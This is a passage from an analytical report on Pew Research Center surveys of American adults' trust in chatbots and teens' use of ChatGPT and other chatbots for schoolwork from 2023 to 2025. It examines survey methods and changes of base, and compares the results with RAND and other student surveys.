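| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
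| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

The 45% is a share of non-users. As a share of all adults, it is about 23%:

0.45 × 0.51 ≈ 0.23

Greater accuracy might not persuade all of the 23% of adults who gave accuracy as a major reason for not using chatbots. Many of them also gave lack of interest or privacy as a major reason, and 40% of non-users said they were not at all likely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months.

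Pew did not ask chatbot users the matching question, but 58% of them said chatbots help how informed they are, and 10% said chatbots hurt it. This suggests that users have some trust in chatbots, since people who thought most of the answers were wrong would be unlikely to say chatbots help. But that trust may be selective. A person can rely on a chatbot for a first explanation and check anything that matters, much as many people who get news from chatbots keep doing so after noticing errors.

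Most Americans who knew of ChatGPT in early 2024 distrusted its information about the election, and most of those who distrusted it had not tried it. Neither that result nor Pew's later questions about chatbots shows what percentage of Americans trust ChatGPT's answers in general. That percentage can't be inferred from growing use either, because people use sources they only partly trust. To measure it, Pew would need to ask ChatGPT users how much they trust its answers on the subjects they ask about, and repeat the question in the same words.

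## Teens and ChatGPT for schoolwork

Each fall, Pew conducts an online survey of 13- to 17-year-olds who live with their parents. It surveyed 1,453 teens in 2023, 1,391 in 2024 and 1,458 in 2025.

In the first two surveys, Pew asked whether teens had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, and the share who said yes doubled from 13% to 26%. In 2025, it asked about chatbots in general, and 54% said yes.

### Reaching teens through their parents

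Pew recruits teens through KnowledgePanel, an online panel of adults whom the survey company Ipsos finds mainly by randomly selecting home addresses. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) describe how the 2025 sample was recruited. Ipsos invited 3,516 panel members who had earlier said they had a child aged 13 to 17. Of the 2,331 who responded, 2,067 qualified. Each parent answered questions about one teen, picked at random if there were several, and decided whether Ipsos could contact that teen. In 449 households the parent didn't agree, and in 157 the teen didn't start or finish the survey. Pew discarded three more interviews with too many skipped questions, which left 1,458.

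The 2025 teen survey had a cumulative response rate of 1.2%, compared with 3% for the adult panel. Pew Research Center gives 2.2% for the 2023 teen survey, but the two teen rates aren't directly comparable. Pew counted parents who denied permission as refusals in 2025 but as ineligible in 2023, so they didn't lower the 2023 rate.

The margin of error for all teens was 3.2 points in 2023 and 3.3 points in 2025. Pew weights teens' responses by age, gender, race, household income and several other characteristics. Unlike the adult weights, the teen weights don't include how often people use the internet.

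In 2025, about 22% of eligible parents didn't let Ipsos contact their teen, and these parents may also be stricter about technology. If their teens' use of chatbots for schoolwork were 20 percentage points lower than other teens', leaving them out would have raised the published figure by about 4 points before weighting.

Parents may also affect what teens are willing to report. The teen answers at home, just after a parent has answered questions about the teen's chatbot use, and may worry that the parent will look at the screen. Pew's published methods include no test of whether this changes answers about homework, but there is evidence from studies of riskier behavior. Aquilino describes an analysis of national drug surveys from 1979 and 1982 in which 12- to 17-year-olds reported less illegal drug use when a parent was present, even on anonymous forms they filled in themselves. However,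 a lack of privacy doesn't always make people less willing to reveal sensitive information.

In a 2004 experiment reported in *The Association of Survey Setting and Mode with Self-Reported Health Risk Behaviors*, researchers randomly assigned 4,506 students in grades 9 and 11 to answer identical questions at home or at school. The setting made a significant difference for 30 of 55 risk behaviors, and students at school were more likely to report each of the 30.

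The *AmeriSpeak Teen Panel Technical Overview*, from the research organization NORC, says that asking for a parent's consent before every survey compromised privacy and probably reduced response rates. NORC has an interest in saying so because its own teen panel asks for consent only once.

Some teens probably hide their chatbot use, but underreporting is likely to be smaller for homework than for drugs. In 2025, 58% of parents told Pew they would be OK with their teen getting schoolwork help from a chatbot, and 23% said they would not. While 64% of teens said they use chatbots, only 51% of parents said their teen does, and another 28% weren't sure. So at least 13% of teens reported use that their own parent had not.

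In a 2019 survey on the same panel, *U.S. Teens Take After Their Parents Religiously*, Pew tried to protect teens' privacy by encouraging parents to let them answer on their own, without coaching. This instruction doesn't appear in the methodology statements for 2023 and 2025.

### The doubling from 2023 to 2024

The share of US teens who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork doubled from 13% in fall 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *About 1 in 5 U.S. teens who've heard of ChatGPT*, to 26% a year later, according to its *About a quarter of U.S. teens have used ChatGPT for schoolwork*. Over the same period, the share who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 67% to 79%, and use for schoolwork among those teens rose from 19% to about 33%. The 13-point rise among all teens has a margin of error of about 4.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

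Teens who have heard a lot about ChatGPT are much more likely to have used it for schoolwork. In 2024, 56% of them had done so, compared with 18% of those who had heard a little. In 2023, the figures were 36% and 10%. The share of teens who had heard a lot about ChatGPT grew from 23% in 2023 to 32% in 2024.

These numbers make it possible to estimate how much of the doubling came from greater familiarity. In 2024, 32% of teens had heard a lot about ChatGPT and 47% had heard a little. If each group had used it at the 2023 rate, the share of all teens using it for schoolwork would have been:

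0.32 × 0.36 + 0.47 × 0.10 ≈ 0.16

Greater familiarity with ChatGPT alone would have raised its use for schoolwork from 13% to about 16%. The other 10 points of the increase came from higher use among teens who were equally familiar with it. Even the 3 points may overstate the effect of familiarity, because a teen who does homework with ChatGPT every week will naturally say they have heard a lot about it.

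Awareness and use didn't follow the same pattern across groups.

| Group | Had heard of ChatGPT, 2023 | Had heard of ChatGPT, 2024 | Used it for schoolwork, 2023 | Used it for schoolwork, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All teens | 67% | 79% | 13% | 26% |
| White | 72% | 83% | 11% | 22% |
| Black | 56% | 73% | 13% | 31% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 74% | 11% | 31% |
| Household income under $30,000 | 41% | 67% | – | – |
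| $30,000 to $74,999 | 58% | 69% | – | – |
| $75,000 or more | 75% | 84% | – | – |

Black and Hispanic teens were less likely than White teens to have heard of ChatGPT in 2024 but more likely to have used it for schoolwork. Among aware teens, the difference is even larger. About 42% of Black and Hispanic teens who knew of ChatGPT had used it for schoolwork, compared with about 27% of White teens. (There were too few Asian teens for Pew to report on separately, but they are included in the totals.)

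Awareness of ChatGPT grew fastest among teens in the poorest households, from 41% to 67%. Pew interviews relatively few of these teens, but the 26-point rise is well beyond the margin of error for the change, which is about 11 points if the earlier samples were similar to the one in 2025. By 2024, schoolwork use didn't vary by household income, even though awareness still did.

Older students were more likely to have used ChatGPT for schoolwork in both years, but the results Pew published by grade cover only teens who had heard of ChatGPT in 2023 and all teens in 2024. In 2023, about a quarter of those in grades 11 and 12 had used it for schoolwork, as had 17% in grades 9 and 10 and 12% in grades 7 and 8. In 2024, the figures were 31%, about a quarter and 20%. The increase among seventh and eighth graders was therefore more than 8 points, because the 12% leaves out those who had never heard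 of ChatGPT.

### Did teens become less accepting?

The change of base also affects Pew's results on when teens think it is acceptable to use ChatGPT. In 2023, roughly 70% said it was acceptable for researching new topics. In 2024, the published figure was 54%. This apparent drop came in the year that teens' use of ChatGPT doubled.

But the 70% is a share of aware teens and the 54% is a share of all teens. Dividing the 2024 figure by the 79% who had heard of ChatGPT puts both years on the same base:

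0.54 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 0.68

| Acceptable to use ChatGPT to | 2023, aware teens | 2024, all teens (as published) | 2024, aware teens (converted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research new topics | about 70% | 54% | 68% |
| Solve math problems | 39% | 29% | 37% |
| Write essays | 20% | 18% | 23% |

Among teens who had heard of ChatGPT, acceptance of using it for research and math fell by about 2 points each from 2023 to 2024, while acceptance of using it to write essays rose by about 3. The margin of error for these changes is roughly 5 points, so none is clear. Opposition was also about as common as before. In 2023, 57% of aware teens said using ChatGPT to write essays was not acceptable. In 2024, 42% of all teens said so, which is equivalent to about 53% of aware teens.

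Use among teens who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 19% to 33% over the same year while attitudes stayed stable, so the growth didn't depend on teens becoming more tolerant. Many who already saw nothing wrong with using ChatGPT for some tasks probably began doing so. The stable attitudes also make it less likely that reported use rose only because teens became more willing to admit it.

### What Pew found in 2025

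Two Pew reports draw on the fall 2025 survey. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) covers which chatbots teens use and how often, and McClain and colleagues cover what teens use them for. These were Pew's latest figures on teens and chatbots as of early December 2026.

ChatGPT was by far the most popular chatbot, used by 59% of teens, close to the share of adults under 30 who used it a few months later. Gemini came next at 23%, followed by Meta AI (20%), Copilot (14%), Character.ai (9%) and Claude (3%). Overall, 64% of teens used a chatbot, so only about 5% used one but not ChatGPT. Among all teens, 28% used a chatbot every day.

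The 59% figure has no earlier equivalent because Pew had not previously asked teens about their overall chatbot use or which chatbots they used. The 26% from 2024 counts only teens who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork.

More than half of teens (54%) had used a chatbot for schoolwork. Most of them used it for a limited part of their work:

| How much schoolwork teens do with a chatbot's help | Share of all teens |
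|---|---|
| All or most | 10% |
| Some | 21% |
| A little | 23% |
| None | 45% |

Researching a topic was the most common task, at 48% of all teens, followed by solving math problems (43%) and editing something they had written (35%). The list of tasks didn't include writing an essay from scratch, the use teens were least likely to accept in 2024. About half of all teens said chatbots had been at least somewhat helpful for their schoolwork, and only 3% had used them for schoolwork and found them of little or no help.

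The math figure is surprisingly high given that a year earlier only 29% of teens had called it acceptable to use ChatGPT to solve math problems. Attitudes may have changed. The questions also differ. A teen who asks a chatbot to explain one step has had help with a math problem, but might still disapprove of having it solve the whole problem.

Household income had opposite relationships with using ChatGPT and relying on chatbots for schoolwork.

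| Household income | Use ChatGPT | Do all or most schoolwork with a chatbot's help |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | 48% | 20% |
| $30,000 to $74,999 | 53% | 15% |
| $75,000 or more | 62% | 7% |

In the poorest households, 56% of teens used any chatbot, and more than a third of those users did all or most of their schoolwork with one. In the richest households, about one in nine chatbot users did. Pew's figures don't explain the difference. Teens in poorer households may have less access to tutors or to parents with time to help, or they may have different assignments or a different idea of what counts as "most."

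Black and Hispanic teens were also more likely than White teens to do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help (18% and 16%, compared with 6%). These differences overlap with the income gap, and Pew's published tables don't separate the two.

### What teens say about cheating

Pew asked teens how often, as far as they know, students at their school use chatbots to cheat on schoolwork. It didn't ask whether they cheat themselves. Among all teens, 34% said extremely or very often and 25% said somewhat often, for a total of 59%. Another 14% said rarely or never, and 15% weren't sure.

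Pew didn't ask homeschooled teens or those who had never heard of chatbots this question. Of the teens it did ask, 67% thought students at their school cheated this way at least somewhat often.

Neither percentage measures how many students cheat. A few well-known cases could lead hundreds of students at one school to say that cheating is common. Teens who had used chatbots for schoolwork were more likely than teens overall to think cheating was common (76%). They may know more about what their classmates do, or assume that others use chatbots as they do. They may also have a broader idea of cheating, because Pew didn't define the word.

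### Why 26% to 54% is not a measured doubling

The 2024 question covered only ChatGPT. In 2025, Pew asked teens who had heard of chatbots whether they ever use one "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai." It then asked those who said yes whether they had used chatbots for each of eight purposes, including help with schoolwork.

A teen who did homework only with Gemini would therefore count toward the 54% but could not have counted toward the 26%, which makes growth look larger than it was. The new first step makes growth look smaller, because it can leave out people who tried ChatGPT and stopped using it, as can the "ever use" wording for adults.

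Even so, the share of teens who have used ChatGPT for schoolwork very likely grew. Only about 5% of teens use a chatbot but not ChatGPT, so at least 49% both use ChatGPT and have used some chatbot for schoolwork. For the share using ChatGPT for schoolwork to have stayed at 26%, nearly half of that group would have to use only other chatbots for schoolwork. That is hard to believe when ChatGPT is more than twice as popular as any rival. If a quarter of them did, the 2025 share would be about 37%, which is clear growth but well short of double.

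Pew didn't measure how many teens used any chatbot for schoolwork in 2024, so the growth in that use is uncertain. The 2024 share was probably above the 26% for ChatGPT, because some teens already used only its rivals.

### Comparison with other student surveys

RAND, a research organization, measured students' AI use twice in 2025 through its American Youth Panel and reported the results in *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026). The share of middle school, high school and college students who used AI for homework rose from 48% in May to 62% in December, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026). Middle and high school students drove the increase.

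Pew's 54%, from September and October, falls between RAND's two figures. This match is partly coincidence, because RAND included college students and asked about AI, a broader term than chatbots. RAND's results are useful here mainly as evidence of growth, since they show a 14-point rise in seven months. That makes it more plausible that much of the increase in Pew's figures is real.

Like Pew's teens, the students RAND surveyed distinguished between kinds of help. They didn't consider most uses of AI cheating, but they made an exception for getting answers, according to MeriTalk SLG's *AI use for homework jumps*.

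Pew's and RAND's findings seem to differ more on whether students worry about AI. In RAND's December survey, 67% of students said using AI more for schoolwork harms critical thinking. Pew asked the 26% of teens who expected AI to harm society for their main reason, and 34% of them, or about 9% of all teens, mentioned overreliance or a loss of critical thinking or creativity. But RAND asked students about critical thinking directly, while Pew counted only teens who raised it themselves when asked about society. Heather Schwartz, who co-directs RAND's panel, told Education Week (2026) that students' belief in the harm doesn't prove that it exists.

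*Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026), based on a later RAND survey of about 1,800 people aged 12 to 18, reports that wealthier parents encourage their teens to use AI more, which could widen an income gap in its use for school. This fits Pew's finding that wealthier teens are more likely to use ChatGPT. It is also consistent with the finding that poorer teens are more likely to rely on chatbots for most of their schoolwork, because a group can have fewer users but more heavy ones.

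Other surveys from 2026 suggest that chatbot use is now common among younger children too. Nearly two in three teens and tweens use chatbots, and most young people say they use them for homework help, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). That share is about the same as Pew's 64% from a year earlier, but it includes children too young for Pew's survey, who probably use chatbots less.

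The highest recent figure for schoolwork is 70%, from Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), a national survey published in August. That is 16 points above the 54% Pew found less than a year earlier, but the two surveys are not directly comparable. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of media, asked about AI rather than chatbots and focused on high school students, while Pew's sample includes 13-year-olds who are still in middle school. Both differences would raise Common Sense Media's figure even if no teen had changed their habits.
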